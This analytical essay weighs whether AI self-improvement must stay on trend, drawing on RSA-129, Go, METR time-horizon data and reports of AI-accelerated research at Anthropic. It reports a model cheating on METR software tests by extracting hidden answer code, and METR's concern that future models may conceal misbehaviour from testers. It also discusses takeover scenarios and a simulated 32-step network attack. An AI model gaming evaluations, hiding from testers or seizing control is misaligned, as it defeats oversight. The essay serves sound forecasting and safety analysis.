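Liang says that the proportion between task size and human effort follows directly from the model's assumptions. The paper's simulations reproduce it but do not test it against real-world evidence. Liang also notes that the proportion could fail if an AI learned while working on a task, because fewer and fewer decisions would be novel to it and human effort could grow much more slowly than the task. It could also fail if an AI pursued its own goals, since it would not need a person to specify what it should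 do, but Liang places that case outside the model. A fully self-improving AI might well both learn as it worked and pursue its own goals.

Liang nevertheless applies the claim about sequence to an AI's own research. This seems too strong, because steps that come in order are not necessarily slow. Suppose ten discoveries must be made in order, and each takes one researcher an average of a year of searching. If a hundred researchers search in different places and the first success ends each search, a discovery takes less than four days on average, and all ten take about five weeks. Real researchers would gain less, but they can shorten a sequence whenever they can divide the search for the next step among themselves.

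Liang concedes that an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a person could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. Take-off could then be fast by the calendar, though slow from the AI's point of view. The need for successive insights would therefore keep progress near the existing trend only if the AI also had to wait for something outside its own thinking, such as a large experiment.

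Liang's bottleneck also applies much less when an AI uses what people already know. For example, it could carry out known kinds of cyberattack without a scientific breakthrough. Jones (2026) makes a similar point about weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to be automated before growth takes off, but they may make the dangers arrive sooner because an attacker can do great damage by breaking just one.

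## Whether an AI needs the whole chain to become dangerous

An AI with a fixed aim, such as reading an encrypted message, has to finish only the subgoals of that aim. Anyone defending the every-route version therefore has to examine how many steps particular aims need and whether an AI could skip most of them.

### The RSA-129 challenge

The commenter who argued in 2010 that new algorithms could make an AI take off fast was thinking of RSA-129, a 129-digit number. The inventors of RSA, a widely used encryption method, published the number in *Scientific American* in 1977 with an encrypted message and offered $100 to the first person to decode it. Anyone who found the number's two prime factors could read the message. Ron Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years, even on a machine that did a billion multiplications of such numbers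 every second.

The commenter wrote that someone factored RSA-129 "only a few years later" because of new algorithms, naming the quadratic sieve and the number field sieve. He was right that algorithms were important, but it took 17 years, and the winning team used only the quadratic sieve. Atkins, Graff and colleagues describe in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* how about 600 volunteers ran it on more than 1,600 computers for just under 220 days, finishing in April 1994.

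Atkins and colleagues calculate that one of the newer algorithms would probably have found the factors in two months on Rivest's imaginary machine, 240 quadrillion times faster than he had estimated. Faster chips alone could not have produced that gain. If computers double in speed every two years, they need about 110 years to cut a job from 40 quadrillion years to one, even starting from Rivest's machine, which was still hard to imagine in 1994.

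However, much of this leap came from a bad estimate. Rivest could not remember how he had reached his figure, and Atkins and colleagues suspect that he miscounted a zero, in which case it should have been 4 quadrillion years. He had probably also assumed a slow method. *Factoring method chronology* dates the first "subexponential" method, whose running time grows much less steeply with the length of the number, to 1975, two years before the challenge. In 1978 the inventors of RSA published a running-time formula for another fast method. That formula gives about 20 years for RSA-129 on the same imaginary machine, though Atkins and colleagues warn against taking it at face value. Better estimates of the difficulty therefore removed most of the 40 quadrillion years within about a year.

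The size of the numbers that mathematicians could actually factor grew more steadily. Pomerance (1996) recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that mathematicians could barely factor hard 20-digit numbers in 1970, and that factoring 50-digit numbers was becoming routine by 1980. The record was 116 digits in 1990 and 129 in 1994. In 1996, the number field sieve factored a 130-digit number in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken.

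Pomerance's quadratic sieve built on a series of earlier ideas. The oldest is to write a number as the difference of two squares. For example, 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Most numbers are harder to factor this way. In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik saw that it is enough to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number, and that such squares can be built by multiplying smaller numbers that are easy to factor. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison later found a systematic way to choose which of these smaller numbers to combine. In 1981 Pomerance adapted an ancient method for listing primes to find the useful ones quickly.

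Even with all these ideas, a good workstation of the early 1990s would have needed about 120 years to factor RSA-129. The algorithm made the job feasible, and hundreds of volunteers with ordinary computers cut the time to eight months. No single insight made the problem easy, so rwallace could fairly say that several subgoals lay behind the result, but there were few enough of them to complete.

The steady public records also gave people who relied on RSA time to switch to longer keys. Atkins and colleagues warned that breaking a 512-bit key, a size then in common use, would take roughly a hundred times as much work as RSA-129, but that an organisation with a few million dollars could do it in a few months. Users would have no such warning if an AI found a much faster method and kept it to itself.

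### Monte Carlo search in Go

One idea, Monte Carlo tree search, made computing power more useful to Go programs. By rwallace's account, the strongest programs of the 1990s and early 2000s relied on rules people had written, and some could not make use of a faster computer at all. Then programmers adopted the new method. The program plays out many games from the current position, largely at random, tracks which moves tend to lead to wins, and spends more time on the promising ones. With more computing power it can play out more games, so its judgement improves.

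After this change, Go programs followed rwallace's rule about doublings, as chess programs already did. The change also made hardware that had been useless for Go useful all at once. Suppose computers had doubled in speed ten times without improving Go programs, and the new method gains 100 rating points per doubling. The first good program to use the method could then gain 1,000 points from computers that people already owned.

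Most progress in algorithms looks less dramatic than this. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic progress in six domains*, found that improvements in areas including chess and Go were usually incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve. Gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Spending partly explains the smoothness. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), which covers Go and four other uses of computers, finds that designers increased their computing power faster than hardware improved, at considerable expense.

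The most abrupt leap in Go came in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with no record of human games and in three days taught itself to play far better than any person. Yudkowsky points out in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that its design was simpler than AlphaGo's, which had learned from human games less than two years before. Learning what people had discovered about Go over centuries was a subgoal that a program could skip.

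In the 2018 essay that proposed his test for a slow take-off, Christiano responded to examples like this by arguing that AI systems often go from terrible to excellent within days of training, but that the finished system should be compared with the best one that existed before. By that measure AlphaGo Zero was a smaller step, because AlphaGo could already beat the best human players. The three days still matter for the every-route version if nobody has built the weaker system first, or if its owners have not had time to react to it.

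### From chimpanzee to human

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last five or six million years, and the result was a species that dominates the planet. rwallace allowed this as the one exception to his rule. He called the chimpanzee "staggeringly lopsided" and believed it lacked only symbolic thought. It could see, move and judge its companions better than any machine of 2010, but even a chimpanzee trained in sign language could not parse a sentence as well as the text adventure games on 1980s home computers.

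Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees were complete animals, well suited to their surroundings, rather than lopsided ones. Natural selection then added a little complexity and about four times the computing power. If that was enough for such a jump, other changes may have a similar effect, and he suggested that an AI's ability to rewrite its own code could be one. Another commenter noted that nobody looking at a chimpanzee would have seen a gap, so our seeing none in ourselves is poor evidence that we have none.

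This seems right, since rwallace could identify the missing ability only because he knew what happened when evolution supplied it. One can call the starting point lopsided after any jump, but doing so does not help predict the next jump.

His better argument was that AI researchers had already tried every promising path. But people can work on a path for years without making progress. They wrote Go programs for decades before Monte Carlo tree search, and by his own account some of the best programs gained nothing from faster computers during that time.

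The human leap may have come from more accurate copying rather than from gaining a missing part. Experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest that culture becomes much more useful as animals copy one another more accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten individuals on average before someone gets it wrong, and at 95% it passes through about twenty. A small, steady improvement in copying could therefore greatly increase how much knowledge a group accumulates, and an observer who looked only at the group's tools would see a sudden jump.

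People can do many things they didn't evolve to do. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that the human problem is much more general, "which is why we can walk on the Moon and the octopus can't". An engineer doesn't need a new kind of brain to build a spacecraft. If an AI had a similarly general ability to learn, it could skip much of the work that AI developers now do separately for each task.

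### A simple core still to be found

Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* that such an ability exists and that someone will find it. He expects there to be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that today's large language models lack and that will let a small group build superintelligence with surprisingly little computing power and effort. By superintelligence he means an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

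His main evidence is the human brain. He thinks the cortex, its folded outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this same brain design to invent farming, computers and rockets.

Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do the research needed for good robot-control software, because the AI will learn to control a robot as a person does, within hours of trying. An economist might instead expect people to do that research, and many AI researchers expect future AIs to do it. If Byrnes is right, much of the chain of subgoals disappears, because each new skill no longer needs its own research project.

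He expects that once the new kind of AI does anything that looks impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will be enough for superintelligence. He says *AI 2027* envisages millions of person-years for the same gap. He expects the gap to last two years at most. At the low end, a single training run could produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence in the same week. He also thinks that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train an AI with human-level ability. None of this depends on recursive self-improvement, which he expects to shorten an already short period only a little.

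One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge potential profits, but he notes that some ideas, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, could have come years earlier. He compares the problem to an unsolved theorem whose proof may turn out to be short. He also argues that anyone who expects a smooth take-off has to name an obstacle that lets the new AI do impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

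The brain shows that a general learning algorithm is possible, but it is much weaker evidence for the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. Human brains needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to go from farming to rockets, and each person still spends decades learning. Byrnes expects faster hardware and parallel training to cut that learning to a couple of weeks, but nobody has built the algorithm, so nobody can check how well it would run in parallel. He also assumes that large language models will never reach superintelligence, and says he does not argue for this in the post.

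Byrnes expects a long chain of subgoals that researchers will mostly finish in obscurity, followed by a short one. He thinks the new AI won't look relevant to anyone until most of the work is done, partly because it has to compete with language models that can already do so much. Someone who measured only the progress of well-known AI systems would miss the first chain and have little time to react to the second.

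### Factories that need factories

The chain looks longest for an AI that needs new physical technology. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) makes the best case for this in reply to Bostrom, who thought a superintelligence might quickly gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take over the world. Such an AI would need computers, energy, raw materials and factories. It couldn't use advanced machines to speed up construction until it had built them. A nanofactory would require parts, which require refined materials, which require machine tools, which require other factories.

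Thinking faster shortens few of these steps. Prototypes need real tests because most of the relevant simulations are far too demanding for any computer. The AI would also need permits, lawyers and trained staff until it was strong enough to defy governments. The essay concludes that all this would take years or decades.

In the comments, a reader called Denkenberger quoted a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which the AI doesn't need factories. It orders custom proteins by post, and they assemble themselves into a machine that builds a better machine, and so on until the AI has full molecular nanotechnology a few days later. The essay's author replied that a postal order would contain very little material, and that to make more, the AI would need a laboratory, which takes time to build and equip.

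Denkenberger answered that the amount doesn't matter if the machines can copy themselves. He thought they might ideally double every 100 seconds and produce a million nuclear missiles in about two hours, or within days on a less optimistic view. The arithmetic supports him, since two hours allow 72 doublings, enough to turn a billionth of a gram into nearly five million tonnes. Self-replication also shortens the chain, because a factory that builds factories replaces a long list of different steps with one step repeated many times.

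But the copies would need raw materials, and Denkenberger had suggested that they could extract uranium from seawater. Another commenter calculated that a single bomb would require about 18 cubic kilometres of seawater, and a million bombs more water than the Mediterranean holds. His own inputs give a tenth of those volumes, but a million bombs would still require about half the Mediterranean. Denkenberger conceded the point and said that the AI could instead threaten people with biological weapons, or think of something better.

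He could abandon one route and name another, whereas someone defending the every-route version has to rule out all of them. But a route that can be named in one sentence may still require a long chain of subgoals. The first self-copying machine would have to find materials and energy, and another commenter doubted that it would survive among the bacteria that already compete for them. Nobody in the thread estimated how many steps it would take to design that first machine, and that design work may be most of the difficulty.

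The essay's argument is strongest against an AI that wants to run the world alone within days, and weaker against one that can wait or use what people have already built. Byrnes mentions a scenario in which an AI first manoeuvres itself into power, and people then spend decades building more chips and robots until it no longer needs human help. The chain of factories is as long as the essay claims, but the AI doesn't have to finish it to become dangerous. An AI that only wanted to steal money or shut down a company's computers would not need the factories.

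### Chains of a fixed length

An unreliable AI can fail to finish even a short chain. If every step has to succeed and the AI gets one try at each, its chance of finishing is its chance of success per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 72% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 90% |

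Raising an AI's success rate per step from 95% to 99% would look minor on most tests, but it makes the AI about sixty times as likely to finish a chain of 100 steps. An ability can therefore go from almost useless to fairly dependable while the underlying skill improves smoothly and on trend.

Being able to retry matters even more. An AI that succeeds at 95% of steps and can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, completes a 20-step chain 95% of the time, compared with 36% without retries. If it can only restart the whole chain, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. In practice, retries often help less than this, because a failed step can alert someone or destroy something the AI needed, and an AI that misunderstands a step may fail the same way every time.

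In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that a simple model fits METR's data on software and research tasks quite well. In this model, an AI has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. The AI's time horizon then acts as a half-life, because its chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by that amount. An AI with a half-life of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

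In the same data, people's success fell more slowly on long tasks than this model predicts, perhaps because they are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. An AI that learned to do this would handle long chains better than we would predict from its half-life. The tasks were also mostly tidy, with clear answers, so the same rule may not hold for a long project in the outside world.

If the rule does hold, AIs can quickly become likely to complete a fixed chain of subgoals, even when progress stays on trend and brings no new kind of ability. For a project that would take a person 32 hours, an AI with a half-life of eight hours succeeds about 6% of the time. Its success rate rises to 25% after one doubling of the half-life, 50% after two, and 71% after three. If the half-life doubles every four months, three doublings take one year.

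The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI models on a chain of this kind. In its simulated company network, an attacker needs 32 steps to take full control. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. In May it reported that a newer version had finished more often.

If all the steps were equally hard and the model could not retry any of them, three successes in ten would imply about 96.3% reliability per step. At 98.4%, the model would finish the whole chain six times in ten. But some steps are much harder than others, and one of them may account for most of the failures. Three successes in ten are still enough to reject the idea that an AI must always get stuck somewhere in a chain of a few dozen subgoals.

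The exercise does not show that the model could take over a well-defended company. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. The exercise was also designed to be solvable, while a real network may offer no way through. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. But the exercise also leaves out an advantage of real attackers, who can try thousands of organisations and need only one with weak defences.

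The testers also chose the aim and told the model to pursue it, so the exercise isn't evidence of what an AI would do on its own. Controlling one company's network doesn't bring an AI much closer to the factories and materials in the 2018 essay. The people who run the network could still disconnect it if they noticed in time.

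## What evidence the claim needs and what the record shows

The subgoal objection is a forecast about a time when AI does all the research on improving itself. That time hasn't come, so nobody can test the stronger versions of the objection directly, but we can say what evidence would count for or against each one.

| Version | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each advance still takes noticeable time when AI does the research | A large gain in ability with almost no work in between |
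| No-acceleration | Doubling times stay constant or lengthen after AI takes over, although nobody has cut spending | Doubling times keep shrinking after AI takes over, without faster growth in spending |
| Same-trend | New abilities keep arriving on the dates that the old trend predicts | New abilities arrive well ahead of those dates because of AI's own research |
| Every-route | Each dangerous ability stays near its own trend, in unreleased models too | One dangerous ability runs far ahead of its trend |

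The delay version of the claim hardly needs testing. Developers still spend months on each new model, and even people who expect a take-off within hours accept that the AI will have some work to do.

### Why a steady trend fits both sides

If a company's AI doubles in capability every year while its research budget triples, each doubling costs three times as much as the last, which looks like a growing chain of subgoals. But in the model with two growth factors, progress could still speed up or slow down once AI takes over the research, depending on how much each doubling speeds up the work. We also need to know whether progress is speeding up by more than the growth in spending can explain, and how much of the research AI already does.

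In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), software engineer Steve Newman made an early list of such signs. He thought the effort needed for each improvement would probably rise along with AI's abilities, and that the feedback loop might die out. He imagined a factory that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. The factory saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to recover its investment. The savings can pay for more research, but far too slowly for runaway growth.

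He suggested watching four things: how fast AI improves relative to research spending, how advanced the AI development work done by AI is, how much new models depend on data made by people, and how much the AIs cost to run. He saw a need for exponentially growing investment to sustain progress as evidence against a take-off, because spending must eventually level off.

### Human data and running costs

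Newman thought that self-improvement would not have a large effect until AI no longer needed human data. Developers have partly removed that need. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), surveys 1,250 papers, about three-quarters of them posted in 2026. They found that training a model on its own output works where something can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and works less well elsewhere. In one study they describe, models that revised their own literary translations mostly improved the style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in accuracy.

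In AI research, a computer can measure within minutes whether a change makes training code run faster, but there is no such test for whether a line of research is worth pursuing. People still choose which research to pursue. Chen and colleagues found few systems that make, check and apply their own improvements without human review. Their survey covers only published research, so it may miss the most advanced work inside companies.

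METR has compared AI models with human researchers on cost in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 worth of human work, though it called this figure very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record.

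GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. People would have needed about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's gain, so if the model used its full budget, it cost more than people would have. METR calls the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, and a model was more cost-effective than people only at budgets below its horizon.

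This is some evidence for a growing chain. The models started from code that people had already improved dozens of times, so the easy ideas were gone, and extra spending on AI soon bought less than extra spending on people. But the contest is a single task, and newer models may do better. One generation of models made no gain and a later one made a small gain, which we would also expect to see early on if AI were about to become useful for this work.

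### What the time horizons show

METR's time horizons are the best-known record of how fast AI is improving. METR estimates them by running each model six times on every task and fitting a curve to its success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A later METR post, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), put the possible faster doubling time at about four months.

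The early evidence supported the no-acceleration version. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which rises towards infinity as it approaches a definite date. But AI was doing little of the research then, so this is weak evidence about what happens after AI takes over the research.

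In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend in time horizons. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. This shortening would be expected if progress were accelerating, but part of it came from the change in tasks, since the old set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new tasks also changed the estimates for individual models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

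The same-trend version makes very different predictions depending on which of these trends it refers to. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 and extends each trend to tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

| Trend since | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
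| 2023 | 131 days | Mid-2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | Late 2027 |

These dates are for a 50% success rate on well-defined tasks, which is far from doing a researcher's whole job. Still, "progress stays on trend" could mean that the same gain takes four years or less than two, depending on the trend. Anyone who defends the same-trend version of the claim has to choose a trend in advance, because otherwise the claim will fit almost any outcome.

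The starting point is also uncertain. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.7 doublings, or about two years on the slowest trend in the table. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could not determine the model's limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

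Newer models have made this problem worse. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. People have been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR uses estimates for the rest. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. At 89 days per doubling, the gap between those figures is more than a year of progress.

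Some critics reject the whole method, including Nathan Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that the results mean little because the tasks are too artificial and the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and it found that AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. This is a strong reason not to assume that a 12-hour time horizon means AI can do 12 hours of anyone's job. But as with the choice of whom to time, artificial tasks would make the doubling time wrong only if they distorted the results more for long tasks than for short ones.

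In November METR published another update on public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". For now, time horizons are good evidence that progress has been fast since 2024, but they can't show whether it sped up again during 2026.

### Public models and unreleased ones

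The Epoch Capabilities Index also began to rise faster in about 2024, and it has no such ceiling at 16 hours because Epoch AI can keep adding harder tests. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released 13 months later in September 2026, scored 16 points higher, at 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

Public models don't clearly show a further speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI is already accelerating its own development, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* he accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Steady growth on this index roughly matches steady exponential growth in time horizons, so that reading would support the no-acceleration version.

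The evidence from unreleased models is different. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal test scores, data on computing power and about fifteen interviews. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the most direct outside evidence so far on whether an AI developer's progress is speeding up. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

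The main measurement comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic estimate, without the newest internal models, was 1.7. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9, which would mean Anthropic makes nearly three years of its former progress in one. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

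Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own further reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

### Spending and computing power

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before. If that growth alone had driven progress, the old pace should have continued.

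This is the kind of evidence that Newman asked for with his first indicator, and it counts against the same-trend version. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted.

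The same indicator also gives some support to the other side, because AI progress still depends on fast-growing spending. Revenue pays for much of that spending. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Nobody knows how much progress would slow if this money stopped growing.

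Total revenue can grow at an increasing rate even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

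Revenue also complicates Newman's argument that spending has to level off. If better AI earns more money and the money buys more computers, spending is part of a feedback loop. The loop is slow because people still have to build the chips and data centres. It could keep progress on a fast exponential trend for years without producing a take-off in weeks.

### One speed-up or the start of many?

If METR's central estimate is right and AI caused most of the speed-up, the same-trend version has begun to fail at Anthropic, even before AI has taken over the research. But a twofold speed-up would only fit ten years of progress into five, which is far slower than a take-off in weeks. One could reasonably call that close to the old trend, particularly if the true figure is nearer 1.3.

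The record doesn't yet refute the no-acceleration version of the claim, because a line that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight shows only a one-off gain in speed. About a year of scores from one company is too little data to tell whether the slope changed once or has started to rise continuously. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but there is hardly enough data for that extrapolation.

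METR's view of bottlenecks may matter more than the twofold figure. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power, including computing power for experiments, would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. Large experiments were the best candidate for holding research to the old pace, so METR's view weakens the same-trend version. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, and says its understanding of these limits changed several times during the assessment.

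Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free. METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

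### How much of the research AI does

According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude writes over 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and a typical engineer adds eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. All these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and Anthropic released them shortly after filing to sell shares to the public.

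They are also a poor guide to the pace of research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The result on training code is an impressive improvement on one subtask, and rwallace could fairly call it a 5% subgoal. A more relevant figure is the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which was 26% in August 2026, but that figure also comes from Anthropic.

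Anthropic's employees report even larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and how it framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that means AI is as useful as having everyone do all their work four times as fast.

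A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. By Amdahl's law, research would go twice as fast if slightly over half of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change. If that is what happened, slow steps are already cancelling most of the benefit, as rwallace expected. But employees may just be overestimating how much AI helps them, and we can't tell from the polls which explanation is right.

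Anthropic's public estimate is lower than METR's. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests could no longer register improvements. According to Markus Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

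The factor of two matters to Anthropic because the company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI makes two years of progress possible in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Whether the factor is 1.9 or 2.1 makes little difference to the subgoal objection. Whether it is still rising matters much more, and none of the public figures settle that.

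So far, AI has sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. In June, METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, but setting a target isn't evidence that the company will meet it.

In 2023, Newman could imagine progress doubling for several years once AI matched elite researchers, but he did not think a sudden explosion was possible at that stage. If METR is right, the doubling has come earlier than he expected, while AI is still mostly an assistant. That would mean either that the work AI has taken over was holding research back more than he thought, or that the difficulty of further progress is rising more slowly than he feared.

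The remaining work may not go as quickly. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and choosing what to study is a likely example. If AI gets stuck there, research could stay at two or three times the old pace for years. If it doesn't, 2027 and 2028 may be the first real test of the no-acceleration version of the claim.

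### Abilities that the averages hide

The every-route version of the claim needs evidence about each dangerous ability, because a single model can be further ahead in one ability than in another. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch's index and 164 on the software engineering part. Scores have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so Astra's mathematics is nearly five months ahead of its software engineering. That gap is harmless, but a similar lead in the ability to attack computer networks might not be. No one could have predicted from Epoch's index or METR's time horizons when a model would first complete the simulated 32-step attack.

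The public also sees only some of the models. According to The Indian Express, three of the unreleased models behind METR's estimate finished training between July and October 2026. A dangerous ability could therefore exist inside a company for months before it appears in any public trend.

A model's ability to hide things from testers is even harder to track. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because more serious misbehaviour would probably be visible too. The Decoder quotes METR's warning that it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.
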